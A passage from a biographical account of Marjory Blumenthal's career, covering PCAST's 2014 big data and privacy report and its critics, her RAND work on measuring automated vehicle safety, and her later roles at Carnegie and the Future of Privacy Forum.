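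Practice since then has been mixed, which fits their version. Large messaging services such as WhatsApp have adopted end-to-end encryption, while junk mail filtering has largely stayed on providers' servers. The revision is a better description than the original of how people divide up functions, but it is a weaker rule for designers because it leaves the hardest judgment to the user.

Blumenthal raised similar concerns about cloud computing, in which customers store data and run software on a provider's machines. Her three papers on the subject were "Hide and Seek in the Cloud", "Is Security Lost in the Clouds?" and "Finding Security in the Clouds". In all three, she was concerned that customers who move to the cloud give up much of their control over security and can see little of how the provider handles it, so they need reasons to trust the provider beyond its own assurances.

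### Running the president's science council

In 2013 Blumenthal became executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Its co-chairs were John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center. Most of the other members were professors, but they also included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) lists 20 council members and three staff members, including Blumenthal.

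A PCAST report starts with a request from the president or a proposal from the members. A working group of members studies the question, consults outside experts and prepares a draft. The full council then discusses and approves the report, and the co-chairs send it to the president. The executive director organizes this work and coordinates the drafting. Blumenthal had done similar work for consensus studies at the academies, but PCAST worked faster and was closer to the president.

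The big data report began on 17 January 2014, when Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to review how the collection and analysis of very large data sets affected policy, including privacy. Obama also asked PCAST to examine the technology. Susan Graham, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas, led a working group of nine. The group had about 90 days.

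Blumenthal "coordinated the development and contributed to the framing of this report", according to the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy*. Staff usually get less credit than this, and the wording suggests that she influenced how the council posed the problem.

### Controlling the use of data

PCAST based its argument on how computers obtain personal information. Some data are "born digital", meaning that a program creates them for a computer to use, as with a record of clicks. An inspector can in principle detect at the time whether a program is gathering more than its stated purpose requires. Other data are "born analog", meaning that a camera, microphone or other sensor picks them up from the physical world. A security camera, for example, inevitably records more than its owner needs.

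Analysts can combine data from several sources and learn facts that no single source reveals. Nobody can list these facts in advance, partly because the method for finding them may not exist when someone collects the data. The same data can help or harm people. Health records combined with genetic information might lead to better treatment, or to someone wrongly losing insurance or a job.

The council concluded that limits on data collection could not be the main protection for privacy. It recommended that policy focus on actual uses of data, since harm occurs when someone applies a program to data and acts on the result. It wanted rules to specify outcomes instead of particular technologies, which would soon be out of date. It also recommended more privacy research, more training for privacy specialists, and government purchasing that encouraged the use of existing privacy technology.

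PCAST had little confidence in several familiar safeguards. Removing names from records gives limited protection, because someone with enough other data can often work out whose records they are. Deletion is uncertain when companies keep copies in many places. The council also judged that "notice and consent", under which a company describes its practices and the user agrees to them, was becoming unworkable as a foundation for policy. Users rarely read the notices, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in its summary of the report, and they have no real chance to negotiate.

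The council suggested replacing notice and consent with standard sets of privacy preferences, which people would choose from an organization they trusted. App stores or other intermediaries could check products against those preferences, and companies would be responsible for respecting them. The proposal resembles the trusted third parties in Blumenthal's 2011 paper with Clark, but that does not show that the idea came from her. Mundie had separately called for a focus on how data is used instead of how it is collected in *Foreign Affairs* that spring.

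Blumenthal's June 2014 slides on the report include PCAST's scenario of a possible future, labeled "not an endorsement, just food for thought". A traveler called Taylor Rodriguez leaves a suitcase outside her home, where a streetlight camera watches it until a delivery company picks it up. A self-driving car takes her to the airport, which has no queues or boarding passes because sensors identify and track everyone there. The scenario works only if the cloud services and robots handling her data are trustworthy.

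### Objections to the report

Privacy advocates had already argued for limiting collection. In *Why Collection Matters* (2013), Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that collecting personal data exposes people to harm even if the company plans no harmful use. Thieves may steal the data, employees may misuse it, the company may change its plans, and governments may demand access. People may also behave less freely if they know someone is recording them.

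This is a serious objection to PCAST's position. Rules on use bind organizations that obey them, but they do not stop a thief, who cannot steal data that a company never collected. Use is also harder for outsiders to observe than collection because it happens inside an organization. PCAST favored access controls that leave a record for auditors, which would help if regulators had the authority and staff to check those records.

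Some criticism at the time concerned particular uses of data. Chicago police had used data analysis to list about 400 people as the most likely to be involved in a violent crime, and Christopher Calabrese of the American Civil Liberties Union told techPresident that the list "should make every American very nervous". Calabrese was not responding to PCAST, and Podesta's team discussed such predictive policing in its own report. His example supports the council's view that uses of data need control, although limits on what the police could collect might also have helped.

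Christin McMeley, a privacy lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, defended the individual's role in protecting privacy. According to JD Supra's account of her views, the focus on use had some merit, but the notice and consent model remained intact.

The working group's membership is another reason for caution. Schmidt and Mundie came from companies that collected large amounts of personal data, and a third member, Mark Gorenberg, ran a fund that invested in data analysis businesses. Lighter limits on collection would benefit all three. Their interests do not make the technical argument wrong, and university scientists led the group, but a panel that included a privacy advocate might have given more weight to the risks of collection.

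Lawmakers continued to limit data collection, though PCAST had moved away from that approach. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. It also restricts later uses and keeps consent as one of several legal grounds for processing data. The council was right that consent forms protect people poorly, but its case for prioritizing use over collection was less convincing, since governments can regulate both.

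While Blumenthal was at PCAST, the council also worked on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and technology for cities, education and health. She left in 2016 to direct RAND's Science, Technology, and Policy program.

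## Automated vehicle safety at RAND, Carnegie and later work, 2016 to 2026

Blumenthal joined RAND to direct a program that covered space exploration, information technology, nanotechnology, biotechnology and citizen science, according to RAND's *Marjory S. Blumenthal Appointed Director* (2016). The publications listed in her Carnegie Endowment profile include two RAND reports on citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research. They are *The Promise of Community Citizen Science* and *Community Citizen Science: From Promise to Action*.

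Her most detailed work at RAND concerned automated vehicles (AVs), which a computer drives for all or part of a trip. She co-wrote two studies on how to tell whether AVs are safe. Even with shared authorship, the studies are better evidence of her own views than the academy and White House reports.

### Why crash counts could not settle the question

Fatal crashes are too rare for a comparison with human drivers' crashes to show how safe an AV is before it goes on sale. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

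In 2016 two RAND researchers worked out how many miles a comparison would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the most favorable case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If its true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be so large that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death:

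n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

At the fatality rate of human drivers, about three people would die over about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Showing that AVs are better than people takes much longer:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show AVs are no worse | Miles to show AVs are 20 percent better |
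|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column is for a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. All the figures are minimums, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other kinds of evidence.

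### A framework for measuring safety

Nidhi Kalra also co-wrote RAND's next study of the problem, which had four authors. Blumenthal led the project, and Laura Fraade-Blanar was the first author.

In *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues found that the industry had no standard definition of safety. They defined it as eliminating, minimizing or managing harm to the public, and concentrated on harm to people. They studied cars that need no human help but operate only within an operational design domain, the conditions the developer specifies, such as certain streets, weather or times of day.

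A developer can test such a car in simulation, on a closed course or on public roads, with or without a safety driver who can take over. Simulation puts nobody at risk, but its value depends on how well it matches real driving. A simulated city could produce the same crash rate in 5,000 runs and still be a poor predictor of the crash rate in San Francisco.

The meaning of a result also depends on the car's stage. During development, engineers look for faults, so finding one may indicate good testing. In a demonstration, the developer shows outsiders that a fairly stable system meets some level of safety, and the same fault suggests the car is not ready. Once deployed, the car is in public use, where miles accumulate faster but any failure can hurt someone.

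Lagging measures count harm already done, such as crashes, injuries and deaths. Leading measures are taken before any crash and are meant to indicate the risk of one. They count more common events, so a developer needs far fewer miles to calculate a meaningful rate.

Disengagements, in which a person takes over from the computer, were the best-known leading measure because California required companies to report them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues considered them a poor guide to safety during development, because cautious safety drivers take over more often than bold ones and a driver who knows the company wants a low number may hesitate to take over.

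Infractions, such as running a red light, are a more promising measure. People who commit them, especially by failing to yield, are more likely to crash later. It was not clear that the same would be true of computer drivers, though, and breaking a rule is sometimes the safest choice, as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a collision.

Blumenthal and her coauthors proposed the concept of "roadmanship", the ability to drive safely without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards created by others. A car can lack this ability even if it obeys the law. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, an article by Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that more than half of the AV crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision, and that AVs usually stopped when they could not interpret a situation.

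One way to measure roadmanship is to define an imaginary buffer around the car and record how often another road user enters it, who was responsible, and how quickly the car restores the gap. Swerving to avoid someone else's mistake should not count against the car. In 2018 the industry had not yet agreed on how large the buffer should be, so there was no standard way to apply the idea.

Software updates complicate any measure based on accumulated miles, because the older miles describe a system that has since changed. Starting again after every update would leave too few miles for a reliable rate. The authors suggested a running average that gives more weight to recent driving:

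new average = W × latest rate + (1 − W) × old average

Suppose W is 60 percent and a car has averaged 10 infractions per 10,000 miles. If an update cuts the rate to 5, the average falls to 7 after one period and 5.8 after two. The average would also understate a sudden deterioration, so a developer would have to watch the latest rate as well.

The authors recommended that companies demonstrate their cars under a common protocol, describe operating conditions in a common way and share more safety data. They wanted each crash studied individually until the cars had driven enough miles for statistical analysis. They also warned that the cars should be compared with human drivers only under similar conditions, since three miles on an empty country road at midnight carry different risks from three miles in a city at rush hour.

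### Uber's role

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the company's AV unit, asked RAND for the framework in summer 2017 and paid for the work. In March 2018, seven months before the framework was published, one of the unit's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The unit made another request to RAND in summer 2019, which led to a second study, according to RAND's summary of *Safe Enough*.

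One objection is that a company that needs to convince people its cars are safe has an interest in how safety is defined and measured. It would also probably prefer voluntary reporting to a government test.

RAND responded that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions and that the framework favored no company or technology. The researchers consulted Uber's competitors, including Waymo and Tesla, as well as federal officials and safety groups. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, and Bonnie Triezenberg of RAND formally reviewed the work, and the researchers accepted responsibility for its content.

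The text gives some support to this defense. It says that testing on public roads involves other road users in a study they "did not consent to take part in and cannot opt out of", and it criticizes AV promoters for unrealistic claims of near perfection.

The recommendations, however, included little that developers would have resisted. None would have required a company to get government approval before selling an AV, and a developer could choose when to hold its demonstration. Blumenthal said the study was meant to "motivate conversation" within and between industry and government, according to the Daily Herald's *How should we measure safety in driverless vehicles?*. By then, only four companies had published the voluntary safety assessments that the federal government requested. Hawkins (2018), in *Self-driving cars need a common language to talk about safety*, expected companies to ignore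 the call for data sharing for fear of exposing trade secrets.

### Deciding how safe is safe enough

In *Safe Enough* (2020), Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues examined how much risk to accept from automated vehicles, a question that measurement alone does not settle. They consulted developers, officials, researchers and safety groups, and surveyed the public. Blumenthal's slides on the study, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, divide the possible approaches into measurement, processes and thresholds.

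Blumenthal called measurement the gold standard, but automated vehicles had too few crashes to analyze and the leading measures were immature. A count of hard stops, for example, cannot distinguish good driving from bad, because braking hard is right when a child runs into the road and a mistake when the road is clear. The count also misses the worst error, which is failing to brake for the child.

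Processes are the methods a company uses to make its cars safe. They include following regulations and technical standards, building a strong safety culture, and preparing a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Evidence about processes can partly make up for missing measurements. But outsiders may not be able to see that evidence, and good procedures do not guarantee that a car will respond well to something its designers never anticipated.

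A threshold is the level of safety an AV has to reach. Most people want a comparison with human drivers, which Blumenthal rated strong in concept but weak in practice. Regulators would have to choose between an average driver and a careful one, and they have little data on how people drive in the exact conditions an AV is designed for. She gave the opposite rating to absolute goals such as Vision Zero, which aims to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries. A third kind of threshold, based on what the technology can achieve, was still in development.

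No single approach was sufficient, so she proposed combining them. A developer would present measurements, along with evidence about its processes, to show that a car had reached one threshold, then do the same for a higher one.

The survey used RAND's American Life Panel, a standing group of respondents. The respondents saw different combinations of evidence from eight sources, each indicating that AVs were safe or unsafe. The researchers estimated how much each source influenced respondents' judgments and separately asked them to rank the sources.

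| Source | Rank by estimated influence | Rank given by respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AV crash rate | 1 | 1 |
| State or local government position | 2 | 6 |
| Federal government position | 3 | 5 |
| AV near-miss rate | 4 | 4 |
| Federal vehicle requirements | 5 | 3 |
| Safety advocacy group's position | 6 | 2 |
| Friends and family | 7 | 7 |
| AV company's position | 8 | 8 |

Survey respondents thought they gave more weight to safety groups, and less to state and local governments, than they did. They found crash rates most convincing, but these were the hardest figures to obtain. Developers, who knew the most about their cars, had the least influence. The survey measured reactions to simple summaries, though, and people might react quite differently to a widely reported death.

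### Trust as a condition of success

In their summer 2020 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar argued that AVs could succeed commercially only if the public trusted them, and that trust would require a good measurement system. Federal standards could not provide that assurance, because they covered the vehicle but not its automated driving. Fraade-Blanar had earlier pointed out that a fully compliant AV could still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

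The two authors thought competition made the problem worse, because a company that competes on safety has reason to keep its tests secret, and one that reveals a serious fault may not survive. They wanted developers to share safety information and compete on other things, and suggested copying aviation's system of voluntary reporting without penalties. They also recommended regular demonstrations where regulators, safety advocates and potential customers could watch the cars perform.

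Blumenthal had made a similar case in a 2018 Axios commentary she wrote alone, *The New AV Challenge*. She wrote that the success of AVs would depend largely on how safe the public thought they were. Companies advertised how many miles their test cars had driven but did not disclose the weather, traffic or time of day. Technical standards might unite the industry, but she considered them too general to demonstrate safety.

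This emphasis on trust continued her work with David Clark on the Internet. It is risky because measures that reassure people may do little to protect them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues had described how regular inspections might have eased public fear of elevators, although failures are so rare that the inspections are probably not worth their cost as a safety measure. They suggested that AV inspections might have a similar effect. But people who wrongly distrust a safer car will continue to have avoidable crashes. Blumenthal's solution was to base trust on evidence that outsiders could compare, but this depended on companies releasing it.

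### What each kind of measure can catch

Waymo has since reported that its driverless cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough that data from a large fleet can support such a comparison, but its value depends on how closely the human drivers' roads, traffic and weather matched those of the cars.

Fatality rates take much longer to establish. Kalra and Paddock's first calculation required 275 million miles without a death. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Both figures use the national fatality rate for 2013 and would change if the benchmark covered only a company's own operating areas.

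Even a good injury record can leave out some kinds of danger. For example, a driverless car might enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction and try to get around police cars holding back traffic, but hit nothing and hurt nobody. RAND's categories help sort out what each kind of evidence would reveal about this hypothetical case, though the example is not RAND's own.

An injury crash rate is a lagging measure, so it would not include the incident. A count of infractions would include driving into a closed road. A good measure of roadmanship would also include the attempt to pass the police cars, because that could endanger officers and other drivers. Counting disengagements would provide no information about a car with no safety driver.

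Evidence about processes could show whether the developer had a procedure for road closures, but not whether its cars would handle the next closure correctly. A threshold based on average human performance could also miss the problem, since a car can beat the average and still be dangerous in one situation. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the related argument that a lower death rate is necessary but not sufficient for public acceptance, and that a software update can introduce a major new problem.

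In the 2018 study, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warned that road work or police direction could change the conditions on a road the developer had approved. They also listed road work in dense traffic among the situations too complex or dangerous to test on a closed course.

Even after one such incident, a low injury rate over enough miles would be strong evidence about the harm the cars had done so far. The incident would be best treated as a case study, as RAND recommended for rare events. The example supports Blumenthal's view that no one measure is enough.

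### Carnegie and later roles

Blumenthal moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2021 as a senior fellow and director of its Technology and International Affairs Program. She continued to write about automated vehicles there but paid more attention to security and international competition.

Carnegie lists *Computers on Wheels*, an article on AVs and cybersecurity risks in Europe, among her work. It covers a subject that the 2018 RAND study had largely set aside. Ordinary safety problems arise from faults and mistakes, but a hacker deliberately looks for a weakness and will probably keep it secret until the attack, so a good crash record is weak evidence of security. The article's main recommendation was that the AV industry make cybersecurity central to how it manages risk.

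*Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* discussed the Chinese government's plans to reshape technical standards for products and services used around the world, and warned that they could have unintended consequences. Blumenthal was also involved in an April 2022 Carnegie event on the geopolitics of computer chips, with Taiwan as the main case.

She summed up her thinking on AVs in a 2021 position paper for an international conference on computer safety, *Learning from AV Safety: Hope and Humility Shape Policy and Progress*. She described making AVs safe and proving that they are safe as separate, unfinished challenges. She thought AI could make the cars safer or less safe, and she ended by speculating about a new role for it in AV safety. She also argued in *Communications of the ACM* that year that cities should address the security of "smart city" technology early and involve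 residents in doing so.

Blumenthal left Carnegie in 2022. She is now a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, and does advisory and analytical work there and elsewhere. She is still an adjunct at RAND.
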